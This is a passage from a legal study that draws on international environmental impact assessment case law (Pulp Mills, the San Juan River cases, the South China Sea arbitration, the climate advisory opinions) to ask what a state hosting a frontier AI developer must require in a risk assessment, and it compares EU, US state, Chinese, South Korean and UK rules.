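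Dugard, whom Costa Rica had appointed to the bench, dissented on this point. He thought the majority had used evidence from 2015 to judge a plan made in 2006. The ministry's terms of reference did not require the 2006 study to examine effects abroad, and the study mentioned only the protected wetland on Nicaragua's side. In 2011 a mission under the Ramsar Convention on wetlands reported that changes to the river would affect wetlands in both countries and that studies should be done before the work. Nicaragua dismissed the report as an unfinished draft. Costa Rica's main expert had also warned of serious ecological risks, though he later accepted that the programme had become less harmful because Nicaragua had reduced it.

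The criticism is persuasive. If a state can defend a study that ignored its neighbours by showing years later that there was no risk, no court reviews the content of the study. A host state could answer a complaint about a narrow assessment of an AI model in the same way, though it might lose the scientific argument. Dugard blamed the error on treating due diligence as the source of the duty to assess, which lets a state use the later absence of harm to argue that it had no such duty. That explanation seems doubtful, because Donoghue also treated due diligence as the source, yet concluded that a state can breach it at the planning stage without causing any damage.

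Dugard also noted that Nicaragua had refused to let Costa Rica measure the river's flow, and had either taken no measurements itself or not disclosed them. He recalled that in *Corfu Channel* the Court had said a state's exclusive control of its territory affects the methods of proof, and had let the injured state rely more freely on inference. That approach would help a foreign government that cannot see a developer's internal tests, and *Pulp Mills* offered nothing as useful. The majority in 2015 did not take up his point.

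### Stricter care for riskier activities

In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on the duties of states that sponsor companies to explore or mine the deep seabed. These states are in a similar position to a state that hosts an AI developer, because a private company does the work and the state is responsible for supervising it. The Chamber held that due diligence must be stricter for riskier activities and that new scientific or technological knowledge can raise the standard. It simply noted the Court's view that general international law does not specify what an assessment must contain, and pointed to the more precise rules of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep seabed mining. Dugard cited this passage as an example of the reading of *Pulp Mills* that he rejected.

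The International Court of Justice applied a similar scale in its advisory opinion on climate change, which the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) reproduces in full. The required standard of conduct rises with the probability and seriousness of the possible harm. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but lawyers treat them as weighty statements of the law. The scale suits frontier models well because an improbable but very grave harm can still call for considerable care. It does not specify which tests a government must require, but it gives a judge a reason to expect more of an assessment of a model that might help someone make a pathogen than of an assessment of a translation tool.

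The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has taken a strict view of when a state must make an assessment, but not of what the assessment must contain. Article 206 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires one when a state has reasonable grounds for believing that planned activities may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the sea. The Tribunal's *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2024), also on climate change, treats the existence of reasonable grounds as a question to be determined objectively from facts and scientific knowledge. Potential harm counts, and a precautionary approach may narrow the state's margin of discretion. Calling a danger speculative is therefore a weaker defence than it was in 2010, at least at sea. The Tribunal left the content and procedure of the assessment to each state's legislation, quoting paragraph 205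 of *Pulp Mills*.

### China's law as a measure of China's assessments

The South China Sea arbitration of 2016 shows how a state's own law can count against it. The Philippines complained, among other things, about the artificial islands China had built on coral reefs. China refused to take part. Its officials and scientists had said publicly that they had studied the environmental effects thoroughly, but the arbitrators asked for copies of the studies and received none.

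The arbitrators and their experts searched the publicly available material and reported finding nothing that resembled an assessment meeting the requirements of Article 206 or of China's own 2002 law on environmental impact assessment. They declined to find that China had made no assessment. They found a breach because Article 206 also obliges a state to communicate the results, and China had communicated nothing. They regarded that duty as absolute, in contrast to the duty to assess, where the words "reasonable" and "as far as practicable" leave the state some discretion. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea later quoted the award on that discretion.

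The remark about the 2002 law did not decide the case, but it follows naturally from paragraph 205, because a state that chooses the content of its assessments can hardly complain when judges expect it to respect that choice. A host state with a demanding statute on AI would thus give foreign governments a standard to use against it that a state with no statute would not. This creates an awkward incentive not to legislate, and it gives courts a reason to ask whether the absence of any requirement is itself a failure of due diligence.

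### Effects that an assessment must now cover

The climate opinions come closest to prescribing content under general international law. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that the broad wording of Article 206 does not prevent an assessment from covering social and economic impacts or cumulative ones, meaning the combined effects of a project and other activities. In its conclusion it went further and required an assessment of activities that may cause significant marine pollution through greenhouse gases, "including cumulative effects". The International Court of Justice then said that customary law requires states to assess the possible cumulative effects of their own acts and of planned activities under their jurisdiction or control. A project that looks insignificant on its own may be significant when combined with others.

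This does limit domestic discretion, and its wording is not confined to greenhouse gases. Applied to AI, it would count against a developer who argues that another capable model adds little danger because similar models are already available. But the Court was thinking of gases that accumulate in a single atmosphere, where each tonne adds a known amount. Nobody can add up the risks of several models in that way, and a second model that gives an attacker the same help as the first may add very little risk.

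According to Foster's working paper *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, the Court also found that states must assess the climate effects of individual proposed activities, including downstream effects. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland explained in a joint declaration that decisions on producing, licensing or subsidising fossil fuels must therefore take account of their combustion. Customers in other countries often burn the fuel, so this is the closest any of these decisions comes to the case of an AI model whose users do the harm. The analogy is incomplete because fossil fuels, as the two judges wrote, "are produced in order to be burned", whereas developers do not build models for criminals to misuse. An assessor can still foresee misuse, however, and foreseeability is part of the Court's own test for risk.

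Foster also notes that the Court allowed states to assess emissions through general procedures that cover several kinds of activity, and she finds the passage open to interpretation. If the same approach applied to AI, a government might assess frontier models as a class and require only a short additional study of each.

### Standards as evidence of due diligence

*Pulp Mills* left open whether international guidelines count without a treaty clause that refers to them. In 2025 the Court largely accepted that they do. Foster lists seven elements that the Court used to determine what due diligence requires, among them appropriate measures, scientific information that states must "actively pursue", and relevant international rules and standards. The standards need not be binding and can include decisions by the conferences of states that run the climate treaties, as well as recommended technical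 norms and practices.

A complaining state could therefore cite a non-binding international text on AI as evidence of what a careful government does. A government that departed from the text would have to explain why its own method was as good, but the departure alone would not prove a breach.

A state that complies fully and in good faith with the climate treaties, as the Court interprets them, appears to comply substantially with its customary duties too, but the Court did not treat the two as equivalent. The Tribunal had already held in 2024 that complying with the Paris Agreement would not by itself satisfy the law of the sea convention. A state outside the climate treaties may show that it co-operates in an equivalent way. If it does not, it bears the full burden of showing that its policies conform to custom. Foster wonders whether this signals a reversal of the usual burden of proof.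 She also points out that custom will still bind the United States after it leaves the Paris Agreement.

If the same reasoning applied to AI, it would put real pressure on a host state that stayed outside an agreed international regime. But the reasoning depends on a dense set of treaties with near-universal membership, regular meetings and an agreed scientific basis. The Court inferred states' duties under customary international law from what almost all of them had already promised, and governments have promised each other far less about frontier models.

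### The Espoo Convention and the high seas treaty

The Espoo Convention requires an assessment to contain at least the nine items of information listed in its Appendix II, many of which match UNEP's list. Bhandari drew attention to the additions, which include the purpose of the project and the alternative of not going ahead. Assessors must also state their predictive methods, underlying assumptions and the data they used. For an AI model, this last requirement would be the most demanding, because a developer would have to disclose how it tested the model and why it thought the results justified its conclusion. An outsider could then judge the reasoning as well as the result.

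The convention applies automatically only to the activities in its Appendix I, such as oil refineries, motorways, large power stations and pulp mills that make 200 tonnes or more a day. AI models are not on the list. A power station for a data centre might be, but the assessment would cover the station's emissions, not the model. The convention also has few parties. Donoghue described it as largely a treaty among European states and Canada, and warned against inferring customary law from such a treaty. Bhandari conceded that nobody can simply impose it on other regions, and noted the criticism that it copies the domestic laws of highly developed countries. That criticism is weaker for frontier AI, since the states that host the leading developers have the money and expertise to comply.

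The high seas treaty, which protects marine life in waters and seabed beyond any state's jurisdiction, came into force in January 2026. Its rules on assessment are the most detailed of any global treaty. An assessment report must describe, at a minimum, the existing state of the area, the potential impacts (including cumulative ones and those inside national waters), uncertainties and gaps in knowledge, reasonable alternatives, measures to limit harm and the results of public consultation. The state must publish the report, and a scientific body set up by the treaty may comment on the draft. The state must consider the comments but need not follow them, and it decides whether to authorise the activity.

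Neither treaty deals with AI models, and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has ratified neither. Their lists may matter indirectly. Under the UNEP guidelines of 1987, the Espoo Convention of 1991 and the high seas treaty adopted in 2023, assessors are to identify gaps in knowledge and write a summary for lay readers. Because the same items recur over 36 years in texts drafted by different groups of states, it is easier to argue, as Dugard did, that an assessment by definition includes them. No court has yet accepted that argument for any particular item.

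### The freedom that remains under custom

Some limits on domestic discretion rest on stronger authority than others. The best established are that a state cannot use its own law to excuse itself from assessing a risky project, and that a study made after work has begun does not count. The Court applied both against Costa Rica in a binding judgment. The duty to consider cumulative effects and the rule that care must increase with the danger rest on advisory opinions, although nothing suggests that the Court would retreat from them. The International Law Commission and Dugard support the proposition that an assessment must examine harm abroad, which also follows from the purpose of the duty to assess, but in 2015 the majority avoided applying it to Nicaragua's study.

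Customary international law still lets a host state decide which hazards to study beyond the obvious ones, what tests to use, how deep to go, who does the work and whether to publish the result. The state may also leave the foreign public out of the process. In *Pulp Mills*, the San Juan River cases and the South China Sea arbitration, no state lost because a genuine and timely assessment contained too little. The International Court of Justice accepted Uruguay's assessment, and found that Nicaragua did not need one and that Costa Rica had not made one in time. The South China Sea tribunal found that China had communicated none. A government that challenged the content of a host state's assessment of an AI model would therefore find no successful challenge of that kind in these cases. Its best argument would be that the danger was so grave that a careful state would have looked further.

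## What do the states that host AI developers require an assessment to contain?

As of December 2026, no country that hosts a leading AI developer requires a license to train frontier models. The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that require large developers to assess severe risks and report on them by the time they release a model. South Korea has a similar but shorter requirement. China mainly regulates what public chatbots produce, and the United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. In most of these systems, the developer assesses its own model and chooses the tests and thresholds.

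These states do not authorise training, so they set nearly all their requirements in legislation, one of the two routes that paragraph 205 of *Pulp Mills* allows.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. The large American developers must therefore comply, as must the French company Mistral AI, the EU's best-known developer.

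Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can designate other models because of their capabilities or reach. The company's revenue is irrelevant. A provider, the Act's term for the company that develops and markets a model, must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the Commission can receive the notice before training ends, but the provider does not have to wait for an answer.

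The article requires the provider to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and the computers that hold it secure. The article does not list the dangers to test for, and it covers only risks "at Union level", so a provider could comply without studying harm outside the EU. This makes little difference for a pathogen, since an epidemic would cross borders, but it matters for a cyberattack on a power grid outside the EU.

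The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, so Article 55 may never apply to a model that a company trains and keeps for its own use. For models that reach the market, the Commission's guidelines treat the main training run as the start of the life cycle that the assessment must cover.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out a procedure for complying with Article 55. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The company first writes a safety framework for systemic risks, which it must finish within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model.

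For each model, the company then identifies the risks, which must include these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The Commission's list also includes threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the Code, a company considers these threats when it looks for further risks.

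The company analyses each risk by testing the model, gathering outside evidence such as research and incident records, working out how the harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity. It compares the result with risk tiers it defined beforehand, allows a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the analysis. A signatory promises not to continue developing, releasing or using a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the signatory itself decides whether they are.

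The company must complete this full process before release. The Code also requires lighter tests during development, at points the company chooses, such as each time training has used a certain amount of computing power. It does not require a full assessment before training starts.

Before release the company also writes a model report, which explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The company sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public receives only summaries, and only where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risks. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

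The Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that has not signed the Code still has the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means.

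### How the EU enforces these rules

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order companies to reduce risks, and have models restricted or withdrawn from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office first used these powers in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a company's answers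 are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. A foreign government relying only on customary international law has no comparable right to question the companies.

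The Commission's capacity to check the answers is less certain. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). Uuk also summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Their criticism is fair, since a company could escape Article 55 by understating its computing power unless someone noticed.

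### The model that three American states share

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, phases in its duties in 2027 and 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same core template.

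All three laws apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later training that adapts or improves the model. The main duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A smaller company with a frontier model must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It does not have to publish an assessment of the model's risks, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train one of the most capable models in the world without publishing one.

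New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, the handling of incidents, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. The company must also explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry practice. Each company defines its own thresholds, so two companies could comply with very different ones.

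According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The wording differs a little. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California and Illinois ask how it "approaches" them. New York's regulator could use this difference to reject a vague framework.

The American laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The victims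 need not be in the state or in the United States, so on this point the American laws suit the duty of prevention better than the EU's wording does.

The threshold is still much higher than the "significant" harm that triggers an assessment under customary law. A model that helped criminals shut down a foreign hospital, causing 20 deaths, would not meet it. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, and risks from lawful federal government activity. These laws therefore do not require an assessment to address a foreign state's concerns about lawful American military use of a model.

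### When the American assessments happen and who sees them

A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," the release of a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card containing this information is enough. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but it must describe and justify the removals and keep the full text for five years.

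None of the ten subjects concerns the decision to start training. The New York and Illinois statutes require the company to explain how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The authorities can therefore learn of some dangers before release, but the reports are confidential and the model already exists by then.

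New York has the most active supervisor so far, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which is part of the state's financial regulator. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the regulator wants the internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and that the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The statute does not require DIGIT to approve a framework, but it allows the office to consider further reporting requirements, so New York could ask for more detail without a new law.

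Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and within 15 days in California. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* treats New York's shorter deadline as a marked departure from the Californian model. The deadlines have little effect on what an assessment contains, though incident reports can show that an earlier assessment was wrong.

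California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties are small, since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. But the grounds for liability are useful, because a company can be liable for failing to follow its own framework or for making materially misleading statements about risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Private parties cannot sue under the New York or Illinois statute, so foreign victims and governments could not enforce either one directly.

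### Outside audits in Illinois and California

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. It can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to examine the material on the developer's premises.

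Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* called the audit duty a first, with no counterpart in California or New York at the time. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the statute, including whether it followed its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe or the thresholds are sensible, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

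The developer publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General may ask to see the report, but the statute gives them access only "with redactions", so the full version may remain with the company and its auditor.

Illinois's duty to publish a framework begins in January 2028, but the section on transparency reports has no separate starting date and presumably applies from January 2027. For a year, the state would therefore require companies to summarise assessments made under frameworks that it does not yet require them to have. In practice, New York and California will already have required a framework.

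California passed two more laws on outside checking in September 2026. AB 1405 began in 2025 as a proposal to make AI auditors enrol with the state and to let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 began as a plan for independent organisations that could certify AI models at a developer's request. As first proposed, both bills dealt more with the supply and quality of assessors than with the contents of an assessment. The Paypers' comparison from November 2026, after the governor had signed both, still lists external audits only for Illinois.

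### Federal policy in the United States

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, as Keith (2026) noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on 2 December. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but only under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 the administration was considering whether to require government clearance before certain models were released, though not before they were trained, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

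The administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI development. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override, or preempt, those laws, proposing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). None of the administration's measures is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), so the state laws on frontier models remain valid unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

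A bill in the House of Representatives would give the United States a national rule. An early draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have required large developers to publish a framework and disclose the risks they assessed before each release. It would also have required audits by licensed independent auditors every six months and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

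The version introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published an outline that would instead let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill's fate will matter abroad, because the outline would also set a federal minimum for the whole country.

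### Why the United States answers for state laws

A foreign government with a complaint about a Californian developer would have to bring it against the United States, because international law treats a federation as a single state. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the conduct of any state organ, including an organ of a territorial unit, counts as the conduct of the state. The United States is therefore responsible for what California's legislature and regulators do. Its own duty of prevention still applies where no American state has acted.

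The International Court of Justice applied this principle to the United States in death penalty cases. In 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told of his right to consular help. The Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, and noted that Arizona's governor had to comply with the country's international undertakings. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day.

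The US Supreme Court later held, in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), that a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in a similar case brought by Mexico was not directly enforceable as domestic law against Texas. Texas executed José Medellín that August despite an ICJ order, and in 2009 the ICJ found that the United States had breached that order. The fact that US law did not require Texas to obey did not excuse the United States under international law.

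The same principle can help the United States defend itself. Paragraph 205 refers to a state's "domestic legislation" and does not require the national legislature to pass it. If the United States had to show that it had determined the content of an assessment, it could cite the laws of California, New York and Illinois. American environmental law already divides responsibility for assessments between the federal and state governments. The National Environmental Policy Act applies to actions by federal agencies, while California's environmental statute covers projects that state and local authorities carry out or approve.

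The state laws, however, leave gaps in national coverage. New York's applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Most commercial models will meet that condition because companies offer them throughout the country. But a company could train a powerful model in a state with no such law and use it only there, and none of the three statutes would apply.

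Notifying and consulting a foreign state at risk, as the San Juan River judgment requires, is also mainly a federal task. Illinois may pass incident reports to the federal government, and New York may share its reports with other governmental entities, but neither statute obliges anyone to warn a foreign government. The United States would need its own procedure for notifying the country at risk on the basis of a report made to Illinois or New York.

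The dispute over preemption is awkward for the federal government because its lawyers have instructions to challenge state AI laws, yet the state laws on frontier models are its best evidence that the United States regulates these risks at all. If Congress removed those laws without replacing them, the United States could not use its constitution as an excuse for their absence.

### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

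China's main rules on generative AI are the interim measures that took effect in August 2023. If a service is offered to the public and could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. This requirement depends on the kind of service, not on training compute or revenue. The measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a very capable model, or use one internally, without filing.

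A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out what the assessment must cover. It lists 31 risks, mainly content that threatens national security or social order, discrimination, commercial violations such as infringement of intellectual property, and harm to individuals' rights. Its predecessor, a technical document from 2024, required companies to test their models with at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of 2,000, and at least 90 per cent of the answers had to be acceptable. These requirements are far more exact than anything in the American statutes, but they barely cover whether a model could help someone design a weapon or attack another country's infrastructure. An official framework on AI safety governance from 2025 does discuss weapons and loss of control, but it is not binding.

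South Korea's framework act on AI took effect in January 2026. Under Article 32, operators of AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, and maintain a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. A government decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and leaves further criteria to the science minister, who receives the results. The act does not list the catastrophic risks that operators must examine or require them to publish the assessment.

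South Korea can fine a company at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for ignoring a corrective order, but not directly for a poor assessment. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The phrase "throughout the life cycle" could cover training, and a strict minister might read it that way, but the article sets no deadline before training starts.

The United Kingdom hosts Google DeepMind, a leading developer, but has no statute that requires anyone to assess a frontier model or specifies what an assessment must contain. Its AI Security Institute has considerable technical expertise and tests models by agreement with the companies, but cannot compel them to provide access. Through these tests, the British government may know more about certain models than a state that only collects summaries under its statute.

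### The rules compared

| System | Who must assess | Risks covered | Timing | Who reviews | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Systemic risks; the Code names weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation | Code: full assessment before release, lighter tests during development | AI Office; usually outside evaluators under the Code | Code: summaries where they help to assess or reduce risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
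| California | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Catastrophic risks: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | By release; regular summaries on internal use | Emergency services office receives summaries; Attorney General enforces | Framework and summary of each assessment | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus registration before development | DIGIT receives summaries; Attorney General enforces | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to register |
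| Illinois (from 2027 and 2028) | As in California | As in California | As in New York | Independent auditor of compliance from 2028; emergency management agency and Attorney General | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | As in New York |
| US federal government | No general duty | Voluntary tests on national security risks | By agreement | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No general duty | None |
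| China | Providers of public services that can influence opinion | Mainly unlawful or harmful content | Before public launch | Internet regulator | A list of approved services, without the assessments | Correction orders, suspension, and penalties under other laws |
| South Korea | Operators of systems above 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria | Safety risks, in general terms | Throughout the life cycle | Science minister | No duty to publish the assessment | 30 million won for ignoring an order |
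| United Kingdom | No statutory duty | Chosen by agreement | By agreement | AI Security Institute, without power to compel | No statutory duty | None |

### Whether anyone must authorise training

In the United States, New York and Illinois come closest to regulating the start of development. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The penalty for violating this rule is $1,000 a day. But the statement is a registration that covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contact persons. Neither statute requires a risk assessment with it or gives the office an express power to refuse a complete filing. New York's office may decide what further information the form must contain, which gives it some room to ask about planned models before training.

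The EU requires a company to give notice of a model's size but not to wait for approval. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model applies later, and the Code lets the company decide whether to continue development. The EU therefore has a stronger regulator than New York, but it has no permit procedure at the stage where Uruguay had to decide whether to authorise a mill.

Under China's 2023 trial measures on ethics review, an institution's ethics committee must approve sensitive scientific work before it begins. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, including the development of algorithmic models that can mobilise public opinion. This could cover the training of some large language models and is the closest equivalent in these legal systems to an authorisation before training. But the procedure concerns research ethics and does not require an assessment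 of significant harm in other states.

Authorities do approve the buildings where training takes place. A new data centre normally needs planning permission and often environmental permits, which cover matters such as noise, water and emissions from backup generators. Under paragraph 205, a host state could in principle require an assessment of the models before granting such a permit. In practice, the link between the permit and the models would be weak, because companies rent computers in several places and one building may serve hundreds of customers. A notice tied to the training run itself, as in the EU, would identify the dangerous activity more accurately. A legislature could turn that notice into a permit by requiring the company to submit an assessment and wait for a decision.

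## How thin an assessment could a host state accept?

A host state could probably accept a short or narrow assessment of a frontier model, as long as the assessment dealt seriously with the dangers to other countries that an informed person could have foreseen. It probably could not accept one that left out such a danger. No court has yet condemned an assessment for being thin, so these are predictions based on the conditions in paragraph 205 of the Pulp Mills judgment and on what judges have said in cases about a mill, a road and two rivers. They also assume that the duty to assess covers frontier models, at least those that create a risk of physical harm abroad.

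### The case for almost complete freedom

Lawyers for a host state would first argue that states have not agreed on the minimum content of an assessment. Bhandari, who wanted a minimum, admitted in 2015 that international law offers "almost no guidance" on what an assessment must contain. The 1992 Rio Declaration calls environmental impact assessment "a national instrument" and requires one for activities that are "subject to a decision of a competent national authority". A government that requires no permit for AI training could argue that it makes no decision about it, so the requirement does not apply. The lawyers could also cite the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the predecessor of the International Court of Justice said that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed.

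The burden of proof would probably help the host state even more. Without access to the developer's internal tests, a foreign government would have to show that the model was dangerous and that a careful study would have revealed the danger. If judges also accepted later studies by outsiders as evidence, as they did on the choice of site in *Pulp Mills*, the host state could use them to fill gaps in a thin assessment.

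### The case for a minimum

Donoghue answered the *Lotus* argument in her 2015 opinion. A state has broad freedom over projects on its own territory, she wrote, but other states are equally sovereign, so a state may not ignore how its projects might affect them. Where no specific rule exists, a court should ask whether the state took due care instead of concluding that it could do as it liked. The argument from the Rio Declaration is weaker still, because in 2015 the International Court of Justice refused to let Costa Rican law decide whether Costa Rica had to assess its road, and the lack of a permit procedure is also a matter of domestic law.

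The burden of proof can also work against the host state. In *Pulp Mills* the International Court of Justice said that whichever party asserts a fact must establish it, expressly including the respondent. A government that claims to have assessed a model must therefore produce evidence of the assessment. Costa Rica could not do this for its preliminary check of the road.

The best guide to the minimum content is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission leaves the details of an assessment to domestic law, but explains that an assessment is meaningful only if it relates the risk to the harm that could follow, and that the states at risk need to know how the activity might affect them. It defines risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known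 at the time. An activity can therefore be risky even if the people in charge underestimated the danger, and harm that no such observer could have foreseen does not prove that there was a risk.

These explanations suggest a test for thinness, though no court has stated it. An assessment is too thin if a properly informed observer, reading it before the project began, could not tell whether the project carried a significant risk to other states or what the developer could change to reduce that risk. The second part comes from the 2015 judgment, which required an early study so that the road's design would minimise the risk. Length matters little, since ten pages on the right danger could pass while 300 pages that never mention it would fail.

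A claimant would have a tactical reason to argue that a very thin document is no assessment at all, because judges have reviewed the existence and timing of assessments more strictly than their content. Much of the litigation over a thin document would therefore concern whether it counts as an assessment.

### What "nature and magnitude" could mean for a model

The International Court of Justice considered the "nature and magnitude" of the Costa Rican road project when deciding whether it needed an assessment, not how detailed one should be. The Court looked at the road's length, its closeness to the river and the nearby wetlands, as well as the hurricanes, tropical storms and earthquakes that could wash more soil into the water. Magnitude in this sense includes how easily the effects reach a neighbour, how vulnerable the neighbour is, and which outside events could make the effects worse.

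Compute, the number of operations used in training, is the easiest measure of an AI model, and the European and American thresholds already rely on it. Like the length of a road, it measures a project's size but is a weak measure of its danger. Better training methods can produce the same ability with less compute, and a small model trained on biological data could be more useful to someone making a pathogen than a much larger chatbot. The International Law Commission treats features such as the source of energy or the distance from a border as indications that an activity may need an assessment. Compute can serve as an indication of this kind, but it is a poor guide to what the assessment should examine.

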